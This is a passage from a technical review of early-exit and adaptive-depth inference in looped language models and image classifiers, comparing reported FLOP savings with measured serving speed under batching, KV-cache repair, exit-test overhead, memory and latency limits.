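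The specialists are stronger still. A 140-million-parameter model trained to always run three iterations scored 1.2236 bits per byte, and one trained to always run eight scored 1.2047, so running the core almost three times as often improved the score by only 0.019. The adaptive model ran 3.11 iterations and scored 1.2196, which is 0.004 better than the three-iteration specialist. Wu and colleagues don't count this as an improvement, because they found that evaluating the same weights on a different type of GPU can change the score by up to 0.0045. In a batch of 32, alternating between specialists with neighbouring depths gives the same average computation without any waiting. The adaptive model scored worse than this mixture by 0.008 at 140 million parameters and by 0.002 to 0.003 at the two larger sizes.

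A specialist performs well at only one depth, though. The three-iteration specialist scored about 1.7 when it stopped after two iterations, and between 1.3 and 1.4 when it ran four or more. The adaptive model scored between 1.21 and 1.25 at every depth from two to eight. An operator who needs to vary computation from hour to hour can use one adaptive model instead of a separate specialist for each depth.

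The exit rule also runs some iterations on tokens that gain little from them. Wu and colleagues sorted tokens into five equal groups by how hard they were to predict after all eight iterations. At 370 million parameters, the rule ran 2.1 iterations on the easiest group and 3.2 on the hardest. But extra iterations reduced loss most for the middle group, by 0.28, and by only 0.09 for the hardest group. Image classifiers have the same problem with inputs that no exit classifies correctly.

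### The test of the possible gain

The bound on a halting head's gain, described earlier, is small because extra iterations improve the predictions only slightly. At 370 million parameters, the baseline's score improves by 0.020 between three and eight iterations. A model trained at a fixed cap of eight is another 0.007 better, so the bound is about 0.03.

For a batch, the comparison uses the number of iterations the batch runs. With a head that averages three iterations per token, a batch of 32 would run about 4.65. The baseline improves by only 0.0055 between 4.65 and eight iterations, so the limit falls to about 0.012. To calculate this second limit, the engineer also has to assume how much longer a batch runs than the average token.

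The test also checks the speed-up, because skipping iterations doesn't shorten the prelude or the coda. Let f be the core's share of the computation when a token runs to the cap of T iterations. A token that stops at iteration t then needs only this fraction of that computation:

1 − f × (1 − t/T).

In the 370-million-parameter model, f is about 0.77, so stopping after three of the eight iterations takes 1 − 0.77 × 0.625, or 52%, of the computation for all eight. This makes the model 1.9 times as fast, which matches the timings, although the number of iterations falls by a factor of 2.7.

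Raising the cap could give a head more iterations to work with, but in these experiments the extra depth improved predictions very little. A 140-million-parameter baseline trained with a cap of 32 scored 1.2081 and 1.2092 in two runs, compared with about 1.216 for a cap of eight, and used four times as much computation in the core. When run for only eight iterations, the model trained with a cap of 32 predicted much worse than the ordinary baseline. An adaptive model trained with a cap of 16 barely improved after its sixth iteration. Wu and colleagues trained all these models from scratch on general text, and tasks that need several steps of reasoning might benefit more from depth.

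### Beating the same model stopped early

Ouro looks far better than these models when it is compared with itself at a fixed depth. Wu and colleagues ran the 2.6-billion-parameter version at its earliest-stopping threshold, where tokens averaged 2.44 loops. It scored 1.271 bits per byte, against 1.253 with all four loops. A mixture of fixed depths with the same average scored about 1.57. The exit gate therefore improved the score by about 0.30 bits per byte, more than ten times the largest lead in the table.

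The gate seems to stop tokens when more loops would help little. It stopped 18.5% of tokens after the first loop, and three more loops would have lowered their average loss only from 0.667 to 0.660. It stopped 30.6% after the second loop, which had lowered their loss from 4.02 to 2.35. A third loop would have lowered it only to 2.31.

The advantage again shrinks in batches. When 32 tokens shared a pass, the pass ran 3.61 loops and the advantage fell from 0.30 to about 0.012. At a threshold that barely changed Ouro's quality, tokens averaged 3.55 loops, but a batch of 32 ran 3.96, a saving of about 1%.

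*Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) gives more evidence for adaptive depth. It is mainly about a scheduler that keeps batches full as tokens stop, but it also reports accuracy on GSM8K at different average depths. The tests used the smaller Ouro model and Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that can run 16 or more iterations. Huginn has no halting head, so a token stopped when its state changed little between iterations. In both models, choosing a depth for each token was more accurate than giving every token the same depth, at every average depth tested. Accuracy fell little when the average depth was reduced to about 2.5 of Ouro's four loops or about eight of Huginn's 16.

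Half of Huginn's layers are outside its loop, so stopping at eight iterations still takes 36 of the full 68 layer computations per token, or 53%. Ouro's layers are all inside the loop, and 2.5 loops take about 63% of its full computation.

Stopping a model at a fixed depth gives a much weaker baseline than training a specialist for that depth, which explains most of the disagreement with Wu and colleagues. Their eight-iteration specialist scored 1.86 bits per byte when stopped after three iterations, while the specialist trained for three scored 1.22 with the same layers and number of parameters. A model's score when stopped early is therefore a poor guide to how well a shallower model could do. Ouro suffers less from this than a specialist would, because its training computes a loss at every loop. But the training weights each loop's loss by the gate's probabilities, so tokens that the gate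 expects to run for four loops do little to train the first two. This probably makes Ouro worse when it stops every token early. On the tokens that the gate sent to the fourth loop, the prediction after one loop was almost useless, with a loss of 8.3, compared with 3.9 after all four.

The studies also use different measures. Schwethelm and colleagues count correct answers to mathematics problems, and an answer can stay correct when the probabilities of individual tokens change slightly. Bits per byte reflects all of those changes. This may be why Ouro appears to need only 2.5 loops by one measure and about 3.5 by the other, although the model sizes and kinds of text also differ.

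GSM8K is also the benchmark where Ouro is most likely to outperform an ordinary model that uses the same computation. Schwethelm and colleagues measured 78.1% for the smaller Ouro with all four loops, and Zhu and colleagues report 74.6% for Qwen2.5-3B. If Ouro loses less than three points when it averages 2.5 loops, it is more accurate than Qwen2.5-3B at about the same number of FLOPs. However, Ouro's later training stages focused heavily on mathematics and code, so any advantage may come from its training data. A two- or three-loop Ouro trained on the same 7.7 trillion tokens would be a better comparison, but none of these studies includes one.

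### How the choice of threshold can reverse the result

Studies often report a method's accuracy and computation at a single threshold, tuned on separate data. Pagadala tested whether the way of choosing that threshold can change which method ranks higher. He froze the smaller Ouro model and compared its own gate with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict whether the model's answer would still change in later loops. After every loop, each method made a single decision per multiple-choice question about whether to stop.

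Pagadala chose thresholds in two ways. Under the looser rule, he picked the setting that saved the most loops on the tuning questions while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy. Under the stricter rule, he also allowed for chance by resampling the tuning questions 2,000 times and requiring the loss to be at most one point in 95% of the samples. He then tested the chosen settings on new questions from three benchmarks. The table gives the share of the four loops saved, averaged over the benchmarks.

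| Rule for choosing the threshold | Probe | Ouro's own gate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of at most one point | 33.7% | 35.9% | −0.022 |
| Loss of at most one point after allowing for chance | 23.9% | 18.6% | +0.053 |

The winner changes because the stricter rule hurts Ouro's gate more. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the gate saved 40% of the loops under the looser rule but lost 1.57 points on the new questions, well over the limit. Under the stricter rule, it saved 14% and lost 0.20 points.

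Neither comparison is at equal accuracy. Under the looser rule, five of the six combinations of method and benchmark exceeded the one-point limit on accuracy loss on the new questions. Under the stricter rule, the probe lost 0.39 points on average and the gate lost 0.08, so part of the probe's advantage came from using more of the permitted loss. Counting the probe's own computation also reduces its advantage from 0.053 to an estimated 0.038. Plotting both methods' full curves of accuracy against computation would have avoided relying on a single operating point.

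On HellaSwag, a fixed depth did almost as well. Stopping every question after three loops met the stricter rule and saved 25%, compared with 27.9% for the probe and 26.2% for the gate. On the other two benchmarks, no fixed depth below four loops met the rule, so all of the saving came from varying the number of loops by question. Pagadala calculated these savings from stored runs of all four loops and did not measure running time.

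The probe also had no clear advantage over a score that needs no training and measures how much the answer options' probabilities changed since the previous loop. The difference in loops saved was 0.001, well within chance. On Social IQa, a benchmark about everyday social situations that Pagadala kept out of the tuning data, the probe stopped most questions early and lost 3.26 points of accuracy, while Ouro's own gate stayed within the one-point limit.

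## What average FLOPs leave out when a model serves requests

The adaptive looped models lost nearly all of their lead once Wu and colleagues counted the iterations a whole batch had to run. Other early-exit networks lose savings in this and several other ways when they serve requests. A rented graphics processor (GPU) costs the same per hour whether it is calculating or waiting, so the cost of an answer depends on how many answers it finishes per hour.

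### Why fewer FLOPs can take just as long

Before a GPU can run a layer, it has to copy the layer's weights from its main memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. When it generates one token for one request, it uses each weight once, and the copying takes much longer than the arithmetic. Servers therefore process many requests together, so that the GPU copies the weights only once for the whole batch. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (Liu, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) reports that a step of Llama-2-70B on a single GPU took 25.4 milliseconds for 16 requests and 28.1 for 47, so almost three times as many tokens took only about 10% longer. If 31 of the 47 tokens skipped the deeper layers, those layers would need two thirds fewer FLOPs but take almost as long, because the GPU would still have to copy their weights for the other 16.

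Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki (2026), in *vSkipper*, found an even larger mismatch in FlexiDepth, a version of Llama-3-8B with small gates that let each token skip any of the last 16 layers. Tokens skip individual layers instead of skipping all the remaining ones, but the server has the same problem. FlexiDepth skips 8 of its 32 layers on average, yet it generated text 21.0% more slowly than the unmodified model with one request and 14.6% more slowly with eight. With one request, the gates took more time than the skipping saved. With eight, the GPU had to run every layer that any of the eight tokens used.

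### Waiting for the deepest token

Suppose each token stops at an exit with probability 0.9, independently of the others. All the tokens in a batch of 8 stop there 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43), but in a batch of 32 they all stop about 3% of the time. Otherwise at least one token continues, and the GPU has to read the deeper layers' weights.

In the earlier example, a large network uses 4 units of computation in full and 1 at its exit, and a small network uses 2. If 90% of tokens stop at the exit, the large network uses 1.3 units on average, 35% less than the small one. But in a batch of 32 tokens, if they exit independently, there is about a 97% chance that at least one continues past the exit. When the time spent reading weights determines speed, a step therefore takes 1 + 0.97 × 3, or about 3.9 units of time on average. The small network takes 2, so it is nearly twice as fast even though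 it does about 50% more arithmetic.

A server could instead make the whole batch stop or continue together. Liu and colleagues tried this with batches of 64 requests on a Llama-2-13B trained with the LayerSkip recipe. The model had an exit after layer 15 of 40, and they set the threshold so that about half the tokens would stop early. The table gives results on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

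| Rule | Tokens that stop early | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No early exit | – | 46.8% |
| Each request runs alone | 50.1% | 43.0% |
| Batch stops only if every token would | 0.1% | 46.2% |
| Batch stops if more than half would | 91.9% | 13.2% |
| Batch stops if any token would | 100% | 8.8% |

Requiring all requests in a batch to agree before exiting early removes the saving. Majority voting makes the answers much worse, because it makes some tokens exit before they are ready and every later token builds on them.

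The researchers' own system, DREX, follows each token's exit decision but holds the tokens that continue so that it can process them together. Suppose it serves 100 requests, and 90% of tokens exit a quarter of the way through the layers. In the first step, the GPU runs only that first quarter. About 90 requests get their token and move on to the next one, and the other 10 wait at the exit. The second step runs those 90 requests, and 9 of them join the 10 already waiting. The third and fourth steps run 81 and 73 requests. The fifth runs 66, and then the GPU reads the deeper layers' weights once for all the waiting tokens.

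These five steps take as long as two full passes (four quarter passes and one full one) and produce about 410 tokens. Two full passes without exits would produce 200, so exits raise throughput 2.05 times. A request running alone would gain more, 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.75), or 3.1 times. In a variant, a waiting request continues from the exit's best guess at the token, and the next deep pass checks that guess.

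With simulated exits at these rates, and guesses that were right 40% of the time, DREX made Llama-2-70B 2.22 to 2.24 times as fast as without exits. Skipping the deeper layers for the tokens that stopped, without making the others wait, gained at most 7%. In the earlier example, a 2.23-fold speedup cuts the large network's time to about 1.8 units per token, compared with 2 for the small network. The large network's 35% advantage in FLOPs thus shrinks to about 10% in time, even with a scheduler built for early exits.

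Liu and colleagues simulated the exits because none of the models they served exits that often without losing much quality. On real LayerSkip models summarising news, the gain was 1.58 to 1.91 times, with summary scores within 1.4 points of the full model's. On GSM8K mathematics problems, the exits alone lowered accuracy by up to 33 points. Waiting also makes the text arrive unevenly. On the 70B model, the longest pauses between a request's tokens grew to 2.64 times their usual length.

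Da and colleagues instead sort the tokens at each layer into those that run it and those that skip it. Sorting takes time, so their system does it only when the server is busy, which on one type of GPU means at least 200,000 tokens in the KV cache. With FlexiDepth on a saturated server, their system completed 11.3% more GSM8K requests per second than the same server running every layer, and 7.4% more on BIG-Bench Hard. Average waiting time on GSM8K fell by 36.8% when the server was close to capacity, because queues grow quickly there and a small gain in speed shortens them a lot. At a lighter load, it fell by 6.6%.

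### Refilling the batch in a looped model

Looped models can avoid much of the waiting because every iteration uses the same weights, so one pass can process tokens that are on different iterations. Schwethelm and colleagues built their scheduler, continuous depth batching, on this property. In one recorded run of Ouro with 64 places in the batch, all 64 tokens went through two loops, and then one stopped. The scheduler ran the output layers for that token and put the same request's next token in its place. The next pass ran the third loop for the other 63 tokens and the first loop for the new one. Then 29 tokens stopped and 29 new ones replaced them, so the following pass also included 34 tokens on their fourth loop and one on its second. Without refilling, the batch would have shrunk from 64 to 63 and then to 34, and no request could have started its next token until the last of the 64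 had stopped.

The scheduler selects the tokens for each loop one loop in advance, because waiting to see which tokens have stopped would leave the GPU idle. As a result, no token can stop after a single loop. Ouro ran 1.32 to 1.53 times as fast as with all four loops, which is 96% to 99% of the maximum speedup its exits allowed. Huginn's speedup was 1.30 to 1.37 times. Half of Huginn's layers are outside the loop and must run before a new token can enter it, so Huginn was usually faster without replacing stopped tokens with new ones.

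Early exit did not speed up processing prompts, which took between 3.7% and 36% of GPU time. If processing prompts takes 36% of the time and early exit makes generating text 1.6 times as fast, the whole job runs about 1.3 times as fast (1/(0.36 + 0.64/1.6)).

These gains are relative to the same model at full depth. An Ouro trained to run exactly three loops would be about 1.33 times as fast with an ordinary scheduler, and a two-loop version would be about twice as fast.

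### Gaps in the KV cache

Each layer of a language model reads the keys and values it stored for earlier tokens. A token that exits after layer 8 stores nothing at layers 9 and above, so those layers have no keys and values for it when a later token goes deeper. Researchers have tried several ways to fix this.

| Repair | What happens | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute | The exited token runs the missing layers once a later token needs them | Most of the skipped computation comes back |
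| Copy | Each skipped layer computes keys and values from the exited token's last state | Errors grow with model size and text length |
| Mask | Deeper layers ignore tokens that exited | Later tokens lose context |
| Restrict depth | No token may go deeper than the one before it | A hard token late in the text cannot use the full model |
| Share | A cheap substitute for each skipped layer writes into the same cache | The exited token still passes through every substitute |

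Bae (2025), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms*, measured how much copying lowers summary scores in T5 models, using an oracle that stopped each token at the first layer whose prediction matched the last layer's. On short chats, copying lowered the score by 0.67 points for the small model and 1.24 for the large one. It lowered the score by 7.99 points for a related model that wrote longer summaries of several news articles.

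His alternative, a form of recomputing, sets exited tokens aside until one token needs the deeper layers, then sends them all through together. When reading weights limits speed, the extra tokens add almost no time. This method saves time but few FLOPs, because nearly every token eventually goes through the deeper layers, so average FLOPs would understate its value.

Bae also compared a large T5 model with exits against a smaller T5 model without them, timing one request at a time. T5-large with exits did better on questions with short answers, scoring 90.95 and running 2.76 times as fast as the full T5-large, while T5-base scored 90.50 and ran 1.86 times as fast. On news summaries the two were about level, with scores of 40.17 and 40.22 and speedups of 2.07 and 2.06 times. Adding exits to T5-base might have put it ahead on the summaries.

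*River-LLM*, from April 2026, estimates the maximum speedup from early exit for Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8K. If each token stopped at the first layer whose prediction matched the last layer's, and neither the exit test nor the cache took any time, the model would run 3.3 times as fast with a 6% drop in accuracy. In the system that the researchers built, a token that exits continues through copies of the remaining layers with 4-bit weights, which share a cache with the original layers. The copies run about 2.4 times as fast as the originals and store nearly the same keys and values.

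With one request at a time, the method made Llama 3.2 1B 2.16 times as fast on GSM8K, 1.88 times as fast on harder mathematics and 1.71 times as fast on programming. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 33.2% to 29.3%. A stricter threshold restored the accuracy, but tokens then used 15 of the 16 full-precision layers on average, which left almost no room for a speed-up. The speed-up comes mainly from smaller weights, since every token still passes through 16 layers, whether full-precision or not.

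Converting the whole model to 4 bits instead gave a slightly larger speedup (2.31 times) but scored only 25.1%. Much of that loss came from the conversion method. With a better method on Llama 3.1 8B, the fully converted model scored 76.2% at 48.1 tokens per second, while the version with exits scored about one point higher, 77.3%, at 46.9 tokens per second.

The same tests include Phi4-mini, which has about half as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B and always runs all its layers. It solved 82.1% of the GSM8K problems at 71.4 tokens per second, while Llama 3.1 8B with exits solved 74.4% at 45.0. Llama 3.1 8B with exits was also slower and less accurate on the other two tests. The two models come from different developers and were trained on different data, so the comparison is weak evidence about early exit itself. But someone choosing between them for mathematics on that GPU would do better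 with Phi4-mini.

### What the exit test costs

Each softmax exit test scores the whole vocabulary. According to Liu and colleagues, the matrix that does this has 0.4% as many weights as Llama-2-70B, 1.3% as many as Llama-2-13B and 6.5% as many as Llama-3.1-8B. Testing after each of the 70B model's 80 layers would therefore add about 30% to its arithmetic, and testing after each of the 8B model's 32 layers would add more than 200%.

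Overhead that average FLOPs leave out can cancel the whole gain from early exit. CALM's softmax rule saved time on a model with eight decoder layers. When Bae tested CALM on larger models, with thresholds that kept 99% of the full model's quality, it ran at 65% to 86% of the full model's speed on all four summarisation tasks. It matched the full model's speed on translation and doubled it on question answering. Part of the slowdown came from copying states into the skipped layers.

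Testing at only one layer adds much less overhead, as does a test that doesn't compute scores over the vocabulary. *River-LLM* compares a token's state before and after a layer, which takes about 100 microseconds, while producing a token takes about 22 milliseconds. Even a fast test does not help if tokens exit too late.

*TIDE* (Jaber and Jaber, March 2026) describes a system with small gates after every fourth layer. Every prompt token tested exited early, as did 98% to 99% of the tokens in a generated answer. But throughput rose by at most 8.1%, and it fell by 16.3% in one test with eight requests at a time. Of 322 prompt tokens in a 32-layer model, 306 exited at layer 31 and 16 at layer 11. In a 36-layer model at the default threshold, all 155 prompt tokens exited at layer 35.

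Those exits may not have been early. The paper's formula for placing the gates numbers the layers from zero, so layer 31 appears to be the 32nd and last. The gates learned to fire when a layer's state closely matched the final one, and the last layer's state matches itself, which would explain an exit rate of 100%. Jaber and Jaber also acknowledge that the system runs every layer for every token and only then chooses which layer's state to use, so none of the change in speed can come from skipped layers.

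### Memory, training and the slowest answer

A server has to store the whole large network even if most inputs use only a third of it. At two bytes per weight, Llama-2-13B takes about 26 gigabytes and Llama-2-7B about 14. A 24-gigabyte graphics card can hold the smaller model with room for its KV cache, but not the larger one.

Early exit doesn't usually shrink the cache either, because the skipped layers need entries too. Based on figures from Da and colleagues, Llama-3-8B stores about 4 kilobytes per token at each layer, so a 1,000-token conversation takes about 128 megabytes regardless of where its tokens exit. With less free memory, fewer requests fit in a batch and each one costs more to serve. Looped models are an exception because extra iterations need no extra weights, and if all the iterations share one set of cache entries, the cache doesn't grow with depth either.

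Training also takes more computation, since every example goes forward and backward through all the layers. ThinkingViT, for example, needs 1.25 billion more multiply-add pairs per image than DeiT-Small when every layer runs. A training step takes roughly three times the computation of a forward pass, so the difference is about 3.75 billion pairs per training image. Early exit saves 1.88 billion pairs per image in use, so it takes about two images in use to offset one in training. For 300 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million images, the savings offset the extra training computation after about 770 million images in use. Including the training of the DeiT-Tiny that ThinkingViT started from would roughly double that number.

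The exit heads also slow down every input that doesn't exit early. In *Early-Exit DNN Inference on HMPSoCs*, Khalilian, Aghapour and colleagues (2025) timed image classifiers on a small embedded board. The figures are milliseconds per image on the board's GPU.

| Network | Without exits | With exits, average | With exits, slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 36.6 | 18.6 | 48.8 |
| ResNet50 | 204.3 | 98.9 | 320.6 |
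| VGG16 | 56.8 | 46.5 | 65.7 |

An application with a deadline, such as a driving system, has to plan for the values in the last column. A small network run to completion takes nearly the same time on every image.

Average FLOPs depend on how many images are easy enough to leave early. With a threshold of 0.9, 55% of clean images left ResNet18 at the first exit, but fewer than 10% of images with added random noise did. If images could leave only at the first exit or the last layer, about 35% would have to leave at the first exit for early exits to save any time, so they would probably slow the network down on noisy images.

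Khalilian and colleagues reduced worst-case latency by running the exit heads on one processor while the main network continued on another. ResNet18's slowest images then took 35.3 milliseconds, slightly less than the network without exits took, and average latency barely changed.

### Where average FLOPs predict cost well

Average FLOPs are most useful for a device that handles one input at a time, such as a battery-powered camera. No input waits for another, and when the network stops early, the device doesn't read the remaining weights. Under these conditions, BranchyNet's CPU timings matched its average depth almost exactly. A shorter run also tends to use less energy, although the processor draws some power when idle. The exit heads still have to be small, and the images have to resemble those used to set the threshold.

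With very large batches, running time can again track FLOPs more closely, because arithmetic then takes longer than reading weights. Liu and colleagues measured a gain of 1.97 times on Llama-3.1-8B with a batch of 527 requests and the same simulated exits as before. Skipping the deeper layers for tokens that had exited did about as well as holding tokens back. The gain was still well below the 3.1 times expected from the average depth.

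Even on a device that handles one image at a time, the large network will be slower than the small one if its first exit comes too late. On the embedded board, ResNet50 took at least 77 milliseconds to reach its first exit and classify an image there, while ResNet18 ran all its layers in 37 milliseconds, so no exit threshold could make ResNet50 as fast as ResNet18. ResNet18 was right on 81.8% of the CIFAR-100 images, compared with 83.6% for ResNet50 with exits.
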